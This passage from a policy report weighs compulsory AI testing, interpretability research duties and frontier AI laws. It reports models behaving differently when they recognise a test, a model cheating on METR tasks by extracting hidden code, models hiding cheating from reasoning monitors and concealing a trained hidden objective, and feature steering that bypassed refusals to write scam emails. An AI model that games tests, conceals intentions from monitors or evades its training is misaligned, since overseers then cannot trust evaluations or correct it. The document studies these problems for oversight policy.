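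Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, though. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), although the researchers could match test and real cases only roughly. A model's success depended on what it thought the test was about. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it took the genuine warning for a trick.

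A small experiment on an Anthropic model found the opposite effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

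Tests can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, and the size of the error varies from model to model. A regulator therefore can't correct for it by tightening the threshold by a fixed margin.

More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI builds some from real conversations, but warns that small inconsistencies in a simulated tool's replies can still reveal the test, and that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Checking a model's written reasoning for mentions of tests isn't enough either, because its internal activity can show signs of test recognition even when it writes nothing about a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found such internal signs in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

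### Tests that run out

A test also stops being informative when models become too capable for it. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated.

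| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

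A shortage of long tasks made the problem worse. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks. Replacing such tasks is slow because someone has to establish how long each one takes a skilled person, and even one trial of a task that takes a person 200 hours is expensive.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring but covered under the other two methods. A company's lawyers could defend any of the three, because cheating breaks the rules of the test but also shows what the model can do when nobody enforces them.

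METR still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that this review didn't change its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Testers who miss what a model can do

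Some abilities go unmeasured because testers don't bring them out. Tests of evaluation awareness have this problem too. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen to suit one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08 on their scale, which is more than the difference between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study. Anthropic raised a related concern in November about tests that use a single prompt, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after the user reframes it several times.

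Testers can find out how good their methods are by trying them on a model known to have the ability in question, which Kaur calls a positive control. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's methods reveal the ability in 90% of attempts on dangerous models and wrongly suggest it in 10% of attempts on safe ones. If the team then finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If the methods wrongly suggested the ability in 85% of attempts on safe models, finding nothing would reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (0.15/0.1). Kaur says that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

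Good methods also take time. An expert who spends two weeks adapting each attack to the model's last answer has completed one independent trial, even if it involved hundreds of prompts. One team could complete about two such trials in a 30-day window. Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal would let a company release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the strength of the duty would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff. Gottheimer's bill has the same weakness.

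### What a test can prove

Advocates can concede most of this and still want compulsory tests, because a test can prove that a model is dangerous even if it can't prove that it is safe, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in 2023. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that evaluation awareness doesn't undermine a finding of danger. A model that produces working instructions for a weapon is able to produce them, whether or not it thought it was being tested.

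For rare failures, one bad result is also much more informative than many good ones. Suppose testers want to know whether a model fails once in 10,000 runs or once in 20,000. Seeing 520 runs without a failure would lower the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while seeing one failure in 520 runs would nearly double them.

Inconclusive tests can be useful too. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A law could require any developer who can't rule out a serious danger to act as though it were real. But testers can never entirely rule out a rare failure, so unless the law also specified which safeguards are enough, no developer could release a model.

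Compulsory testing could also improve the tests. When Kaur reviewed nine published safety documents, only one result came with both the exact number of harmful responses and the exact number of trials. Companies already have these two figures, and without them nobody can calculate even the rule-of-three bound. A law could also make it routine for companies to compare test results with coding records, as OpenAI did. Outsiders don't have the records to do this, and other developers have little reason to publish a comparison that makes their own tests look bad.

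Kaur compares this with medicine, where early regulators took the absence of harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After thalidomide and other failures, they began to require trials large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make. The comparison is encouraging about sample sizes but less so about evaluation awareness, because a drug can't recognise that it is being tested. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure stops working as a remedy when a system can game its own evaluation, because a misleading result is still misleading when published in full. That is a good reason not to rely on published test scores alone, but a weaker reason to keep them secret, since researchers discovered evaluation awareness by examining test results closely.

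A duty to test models creates demand for tests, but not necessarily for good ones. A company that has to pass a test would prefer a lenient tester, and testers who depend on companies for business have a reason to be lenient. The duty is more likely to improve testing methods if someone other than the developer chooses the tester or checks the tester's work.

### Could a weak test do harm?

People could take fewer precautions with a model that has passed a test. Suppose 10 models out of 100 are dangerous, and companies' ordinary safeguards prevent half of the harm these would cause. The remaining harm equals that from 5 dangerous models without safeguards. Now a law requires a test that catches 6 of the 10, and companies drop their safeguards on every model that passes. Four dangerous models reach the public without safeguards, which is slightly better than before. If the test catches only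 4, then 6 reach the public and the law has made matters worse.

The harm in this example comes from dropping the safeguards, so a law could require the same basic safeguards whatever the test results and use tests only to add more. But developers would then gain nothing by passing and could lose a lot by finding a danger, so they would have a reason to test less rigorously. Independent testers and positive controls would matter more under such a law.

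METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol suggests another reason to be careful with good results. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR says it could become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional tests before release can't settle whether such models really misbehave less or just hide it better, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A law that rewarded only clean results would encourage developers to train away the visible signs of misbehaviour.

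Lawmakers could also lock in a poor method. A statute that had named METR's time horizon as the official measure would have run into trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting an agency choose the method would only partly solve this because, as Khan notes, American agencies must normally consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule. That takes time, but it also makes it harder for companies to privately persuade the agency to make convenient changes. Khan thinks public reporting is the part of OpenAI's proposal that could start soonest, because companies' existing reports and state laws provide templates.

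A statute that doesn't prescribe methods could still require developers to report their sample sizes, test conditions and positive controls, and to state what the results leave open. It could also set the standard of evidence. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should ask for 915 independent runs without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from one half as high. For 1 in 10,000 the figure is 92,097, and for 1 in 100,000 it is about 921,000, far beyond Kaur's practical ceiling. At that point the developer needs another kind of evidence rather than a bigger test, such as monitoring during use, strict limits on what the model can reach, or an explanation of its behaviour based on its internal computations.

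## What would a commitment to interpretability and alignment research contain, and what could it deliver?

Researchers can currently explain only small parts of how a model reaches its decisions, so advocates want companies to commit to more research.

A general promise to do research is hard to check, so a duty has to specify something a company does or hands over. There are four main candidates.

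| Duty | How an outsider could check it | How a company could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend a fixed share of money, computing power or staff time on the research | Read the accounts and the usage logs of the company's computers | Relabel product work as safety work |
| Publish the results | Read them, and compare them with a list of projects made in advance | Publish minor findings and hold back awkward ones |
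| Use interpretability evidence in release decisions | Rerun the analysis that the company relied on | Choose a tool that is unlikely to find anything |
| Keep models' written reasoning legible to monitors | Measure how often a monitor catches planted misbehaviour | Train the model until its reasoning merely looks clean |

### How much should a company spend?

Bengio and colleagues asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, a share they described as comparable to what those organisations spent on making AI more capable. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. The third would cover interpretability and alignment, but also reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities, assessing risks to society and defending against AI-enabled attacks, so a company could reach it while spending very little on studying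 how its models work.

OpenAI made a narrower promise in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, it dedicated computing power to aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." It set up a team for this work and disbanded it less than a year later.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024) that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*). OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

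It is hard to say exactly what OpenAI would have had to do to keep its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted computing power that the new team never received toward the promise.

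"Secured to date" was another weakness, because it tied the promise to a fixed amount of compute while the company's total was growing quickly. OpenAI's spending on compute has roughly tripled each year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its supply annually has 4,000 units over four years (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700). Giving safety research 20 units every year, which is a generous reading of the promise, would amount to 2% of that total, and giving it 20 units once would amount to 0.5%.

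A promise about staff would have been easier to check but wouldn't have solved the team's problem. The team had about 25 people but too few chips, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Headcount will also become a worse measure of research as AI agents do more of the work.

### What do companies spend now?

Few public figures show how much AI companies devote to safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, while AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These estimates cover one company for one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety.

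The 6% is a share of research compute, but some proposals use a share of all compute, and converting between them takes some guesswork. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If research and development took between half and three-quarters of the total, safety work got 3–4.5% of all compute. One estimate puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter at nearly $10 billion (You), so safety's share would be very roughly $300–450 million a quarter.

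That is a lot of money for a young research field, but 6% is less than a fifth of the share that Bengio and colleagues wanted. The comparison is loose because their share was of whole budgets, including salaries, and covered more subjects.

Anthropic wants such figures to become routine. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and says that the outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed will monitor such measures. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could check the total fairly easily, but deciding what counts as safety work is much harder.

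### What counts as safety research?

A made-up company spends $700 million of its $1 billion research budget on making its models more capable. The table shows how the safety share grows as the company adds the other items one by one.

| Work | Cost | Safety share if the company counts everything down to this row |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and long-term alignment research | $40 million | 4% |
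| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $30 million | 7% |
| Containing and monitoring AI agents | $30 million | 10% |
| Filters against misuse of the product | $50 million | 15% |
| Reducing made-up answers | $30 million | 18% |
| Training models to follow customers' instructions | $120 million | 30% |

The company could make a case for every row. A model that ignores instructions is misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the company would be right to say that training it to follow them makes it safer. But customers would also stop paying for a model that ignored their instructions, so the company would do this work without any law. If a statute required a third and left the definition to the company, the company could comply by relabeling another $34 million, without changing its work.

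A regulator could write a stricter definition, but most projects probably mix safety and capability work, and the company knows far more than the regulator about each project's purpose. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, suggests a way around this in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish everything it produced, or else donate the compute to safety nonprofits. Auditors would then mainly check that the company had published the work, and would not have to judge whether it was really about safety. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

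The minimum would start at about 5% of all compute, low enough that little harm would follow if companies in effect used it all for capabilities. It would rise to perhaps 25% if the results were good. The starting level looks modest, since Anthropic may already use 3–4.5% of its compute this way. The bigger change for Anthropic would be having to publish all of the research.

### What would companies have to publish?

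The AI Futures Project would make publishing results and code the default, with exceptions agreed in advance for things like code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask an outside auditor for permission to withhold more. The auditor would see the full records and would have instructions to make sure that any advance in capabilities was made public.

Requiring full publication can make the research less useful. A company that must publish its experiments won't want to run them on its newest model and best methods, because competitors would learn about both. It might study an older model instead, and findings about that model may not apply to the one people are worried about. The AI Futures Project accepts this trade-off and is unsure where to strike the balance.

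Selective reporting is a more ordinary problem. If a company runs ten studies of whether its models deceive people and publishes only the two with reassuring results, it can give a false overall picture even if every published sentence is true. Medical researchers deal with this by registering trials before they start. AI companies could similarly give an auditor a list of safety projects before starting them, and a year later the auditor could ask what had happened to any unpublished ones.

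### Finding a feature inside a model

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and most individual numbers have no clear meaning. The same number might rise for legal language, Korean and the colour red. Much interpretability research is an attempt to break these lists into parts that people can understand.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. They recorded the lists of numbers from the middle of the model as it read text. They then trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list as a sum of simpler patterns. In symbols, if *x* is the list, the autoencoder looks for patterns *d* and strengths *f* such that

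*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

plus a constant. The largest version had 34 million patterns to choose from, but on average it used fewer than 300 of them at a time. Each pattern is called a feature.

To find out what a feature represented, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most strongly. One feature was active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge in English or several other languages. It was also active when the model processed a photograph of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

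This showed that the feature was correlated with the bridge, but not that the model used the feature for anything. To test whether it did, the researchers held the feature's strength at ten times the highest value they had seen while the model ran. If that value had been 5 and the current strength was 0, this would mean adding 50*d* to the list of numbers. They then asked the model what its physical form was. Normally it answers that it is an AI without a body, but now it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

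Another feature, more relevant to safety, was active when Claude read scam emails. Claude normally refused to write one, but when the researchers turned this feature up far enough, it did. They had found part of the mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour, and also a way to get past the model's training. An outsider would need access to the model's weights to do the same, so publishing the result is riskier for models that anyone can download.

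The method also missed a lot. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even with 34 million features to search. If the search can miss a borough that the model can name, it can also miss a pattern for deceiving the model's operators. The search can therefore provide evidence that the model represents something, but only weak evidence that it doesn't.

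### How far has interpretability got?

In April 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he wanted Anthropic to get interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to diagnosing an AI system with a brain scan. The date was ambitious by his own estimate, since he would bet strongly only on reaching that point within five to ten years, and he worried that very powerful AI would arrive first. The goal doesn't include a way to count "most" problems when some of them are unknown.

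Researchers can measure progress by planting a problem in a model and seeing who can find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring system used in its training and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

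The result is a good argument for giving auditors deep access. It is less clear how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data and question the model. A flaw that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use sparse autoencoder features to recognise harmful intent in users' requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They compared the features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples which combination of the model's internal numbers goes with harmful requests. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request that it had not seen in training, so the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025,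 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods that measurably help with a particular safety problem.

DeepMind's result is evidence against sparse autoencoders, a favoured tool, but not against studying models' internals, since probes read those internals too. It does make a complete explanation of a frontier model look less likely any time soon. Legislators who prescribed a method in 2024 might well have chosen sparse autoencoders.

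Companies have begun to use evidence from inside their models before release. In September 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported internal patterns connected with the model's recognition that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often. In a similar case described in the previous section, Anthropic found signs of test recognition that never appeared in a model's written reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI gave unusually deep access to four organisations, including Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

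In all these cases, researchers learned something specific that ordinary tests would probably have missed. None of this research came close to showing that a model had no serious problems.

### Using the evidence in a release decision

A commitment could require a developer to state in advance which questions it will try to answer by looking inside the model, report what it found, and explain how the findings affected its release decision. This would be a middle course between requiring interpretability to prove a model safe, which would block every release because the tools are so immature, and requiring companies only to "consider" interpretability evidence, which would change nothing.

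The developer would also need positive controls for these tools, as it does for ordinary tests. It could plant a hidden objective in ten copies of the model and ask a separate team to look for it. If the team finds it in seven copies, the tools miss the problem 30% of the time. Suppose the real model had a 50% chance of having such an objective before the analysis, and the tools never produce false alarms. A clean result would lower that chance to about 23% (0.15/0.65). That result would be useful, but hardly enough on its own to justify releasing the model.

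As with ordinary tests, a developer might train away the signs of deception without removing the deception. A sensible rule would require the developer to keep at least one interpretability tool out of training and use it only for checking the model.

### Keeping written reasoning legible

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is much easier for monitors to read than lists of numbers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another that was cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the other model's actions.

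The researchers then tried penalising the model for reasoning that mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions, so the monitor became worse at detecting this even though the reasoning looked better.

Even without such training, written reasoning can leave out important information. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the right answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Monitoring may still work better for long and difficult tasks, because a model that needs to write down its steps to carry out a plan can't easily leave the plan out.

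A duty to keep reasoning legible would have to cover training choices as well as results. The AI Futures Project gives two examples of safer but more expensive choices: not training against a model's written reasoning, and not letting AI systems reason at length in ways that people can't interpret. A company that makes either choice gives up some performance, and gets nothing in return if its competitors don't do the same. Because developers are racing each other, legibility is a good candidate for a rule that binds all of them.

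Monitorability can also decline without anyone intending it. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. A rule that each model be at least as easy to monitor as the one before it would have required OpenAI to fix or justify the decline before releasing Astra. Without such a rule, a company can disclose a decline and release the model anyway.

Both sides would need to agree on a test to enforce this commitment. An auditor could plant 200 cases of misbehaviour in each model and count how many the monitor catches. If the count fell from 180 for the old model to 140 for the new one, the company would have to explain why. The company could game the test by using a stronger monitor for the new model, so the auditor would have to run the same monitor on both. Even then, a more capable model might misbehave in subtler ways than the planted cases.

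### How is this different from a right to an explanation?

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation, which some mistake for a duty to make models interpretable. The right applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

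Explainability doesn't require interpretability. For example, a bank that uses an AI system to turn down a loan might explain that the system gave the applicant a low score mainly because of three missed payments, and that a member of staff then accepted the recommendation. The applicant can check whether the missed payments are real and challenge the decision if they aren't.

The bank's duty to explain a decision begins only after it has made one about someone. A duty to research model internals would fall on the developer, and would apply even if no individual had complained. Meeting one duty would not necessarily help to meet the other. A company could explain every loan decision to the EU's satisfaction and still know nothing about whether its model would deceive a safety tester, and a laboratory could make a breakthrough in interpretability that didn't help the loan applicant.

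### Can anyone order a discovery?

Parliament can require a company to fund research on a problem but can't ensure that the company solves it. Bengio and colleagues say that more computing power has often solved problems in capability research, but that it won't be enough to solve the open problems in safety, some of which may need breakthroughs. A requirement to devote a share of compute to safety research would therefore guarantee only attempts, and a company could meet it by running thousands of uninspired experiments.

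Raising the share quickly would make this worse. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6% to a third within a year, safety researchers would have more than five times as much compute, before counting growth in the total. There may not be enough people with good ideas for using it. Raising the share gradually, and reviewing the published results at each stage, would waste less.

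Governments can also pay for results instead of effort. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. To make success measurable, an independent team could plant hidden objectives in a set of models. A government might then offer $100 million for a method that finds them in nine out of ten models without the training data. This approach works for problems that somebody can specify in advance, but it does little for early research, when nobody knows yet what to measure.

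The timing of a company's safety research can matter as well as the amount. Gan models a developer during the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human experts. The developer starts with 5% of its compute in safety research and faces a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure the AI Futures Project chose as an example. Raising the safety share to about 15% for the whole period cuts the risk to 58%. Starting with over a third of all compute and reducing the share later cuts the risk to 51%, with the same loss of service to customers. One reason is that knowledge gained early protects against every later danger.

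These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, and nobody has measured that. The result about timing could also reverse if safety research became much more productive as models improved. Proponents of automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the work themselves, hope this will happen. The AI Futures Project values extra time late in development partly because more capable AI could help with alignment. A company that took this view would save its compute for later, but it would then be relying on AI systems to align their successors when it most needed to know whether it could trust them.

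The think tank IFP proposes a conditional duty. Regulators would identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example into making automated research safer. This would avoid requiring companies to fund the field before the money was needed, though by Gan's reasoning the duty might start too late.

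### Could safety research speed up dangerous AI?

Alignment research has already helped produce one useful method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method made models better at doing what users intended and made ChatGPT possible.

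The size of this effect could determine whether a spending requirement works. In its projections, the AI Futures Project assumes that companies put 25% of their compute into safety research and 5% into capabilities, with the rest serving customers, and that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% would. That is equivalent to only a fifth of the safety compute, but it doubles the effective effort going into capabilities.

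Spillover from safety research into capabilities matters most when a rule is meant to slow AI down. If the purpose is to learn more about safety, some spillover may be acceptable. Gan finds that a regulator who has to fix a constant share before knowing how well safety research works loses very little, within the cases tested, unless the research also advances capabilities. Then the rule can leave the risk of catastrophe nearly 6 percentage points higher than a better-informed rule would. This is because spillover gives customers the benefits of better models sooner, which would have justified requiring more safety research, but the regulator didn't know this when setting the share.

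The objection also applies to some of the four duties more than others. Keeping reasoning legible may slow capabilities, since it rules out some efficient designs. Interpretability could help developers find and fix weaknesses in their models, but so far it has had no success comparable to that of training on human feedback. The danger is greatest for training models to do what people want, which is also the work companies are most eager to count as safety research.

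### Wouldn't companies do it anyway?

AI companies would do some of this research without a commitment. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, particularly in industries that need explanations for decisions. A company whose agents delete customers' files also has a strong reason to study why. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But this duty doesn't specify how much to spend on research, so directors could defend a wide range of budgets under it.

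Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down to investors both the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and it claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A prospectus is a sales document, so it may not reflect how Anthropic would behave. Still, shareholders who have read it could reasonably complain if the company moved a quarter of its compute to research with no foreseeable product.

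Companies have the strongest commercial motive to work on problems that customers notice. OpenAI's 20% promise concerned a problem that no customer had yet, because the team was working on AI systems that did not exist. When chips were short, the team lost out. Its co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Kahn reported. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. This may have been a reasonable scientific judgment, but it also moved the company's effort towards research that helps with the next product.

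In the made-up budget, a spending duty would add little if it covered all six rows, because the company has a good business reason to do the last three anyway. It would have the most effect if it set a minimum for only the first row, which is $40 million in this budget. A company could still relabel other work to fit, but it would have to convince an auditor that, for example, teaching a model to follow customers' instructions counts as studying how the model works.

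## How could the commitments be made binding, and which already are?

Some of the commitments are already law. The European Union requires developers to test their most capable models, and California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Neither requires interpretability or alignment research. Advocates who want more usually ask for a new statute, but contracts, company charters and older laws against deception can also bind a company, within limits.

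### Contracts and charters

A government department that buys access to a model can make testing a condition of the sale without a new law. How strongly this binds the company depends on how much it needs the customer. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, $400 million of it from the federal government. Refusing the condition would lose it 2% of its revenue. It would probably accept a two-week test, but it might well give up the contract if the test kept all its other customers waiting for three months.

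OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law includes such a rule for government purchases. Khan says this rule, like other parts of the blueprint, relies on methods and certified assessors that don't exist yet.

A company can also put a safety duty into its own charter. Anthropic's directors, for example, must weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. But under Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the two, and shareholders often gain from an early release. OpenAI's arrangements give outsiders slightly more influence. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a release. But the committee doesn't have to use that power, and it belongs to the same corporate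 group as the company it oversees.

### Laws against deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against American companies that deceive their customers. If a developer advertises that outside experts tested whether its model could help with pathogens, and the experts tested only its hacking ability, the FTC doesn't need an AI statute to bring a case. Investors can also sue over false statements in a prospectus without one.

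This route works badly for promises, because a company that sincerely promised to pause and changed its mind two years later has not necessarily deceived anyone. It also gives companies a reason to say nothing about their testing, since that avoids the risk of making a false claim.

A statute can deal with the second problem by requiring companies to report on their testing and punishing false reports. The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, takes this approach. Whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model, it would have to publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or create a false impression about anything the report has to cover, though good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time would be exempt.

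### Does enforcing a company's own framework weaken it?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves, so legislators don't have to design tests. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies practices major companies already claimed to follow. Companies that were keeping those promises have little new to do, but breaking them now risks a fine.

The drawback is that companies may promise less, as the record on voluntary commitments suggested. Suppose a framework requires 80 hours of outside testing for every model, and the company's lawyers see a 10% chance that some team will accidentally fall short. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine is at most $100,000, and the company may think a credible policy is worth more than that. If the maximum is $1.5 billion, the expected fine could be $150 million, and the lawyers will probably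 want to replace "80 hours" with "appropriate testing". So a legislature that raises the fines without setting minimum requirements for what frameworks contain makes vague ones more attractive.

There is little evidence yet on whether this happens. xAI removed the thresholds from its framework before California's law had passed.

The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against weak frameworks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for them. A company that made a significant change to its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification, which would help outsiders who currently struggle to tell a routine update from a weakening of the company's commitments. For the very largest developers, an outside organisation would judge both whether the framework was good enough and whether the company had followed it.

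The first of these safeguards could be weak. The bill lists the subjects a framework must cover, including the developer's thresholds, but unless the department's regulations go further, the developer could set those thresholds as high as it liked.

### Which commitments are already law?

The table compares the European rules with the frontier laws of California and New York. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

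| | Who is covered? | Must they test? | Who checks? | Can release be stopped? | Maximum penalty | Research duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | Yes, including adversarial testing | The EU's AI Office, which can run its own evaluations | Yes. The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
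| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Yes, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies | The AI Office, which receives frameworks and model reports | Signatories promise not to proceed if they find the risk unacceptable | None of its own | None |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Only as their own published frameworks provide | The state's attorney general. Its emergency office receives incident reports | No | $1 million per violation | None |
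| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 operations | Only as their own published frameworks provide | An office in the Department of Financial Services, with enforcement by the attorney general | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |

The last column is empty because none of these laws makes a developer fund or carry out interpretability or alignment research. The closest provision is SB 53's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers could use, but the state rather than developers would have to provide it.

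Illinois has also passed a frontier law, SB 315. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey compares the three state laws and describes all of them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Other states are considering similar laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and implement safety frameworks.

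New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

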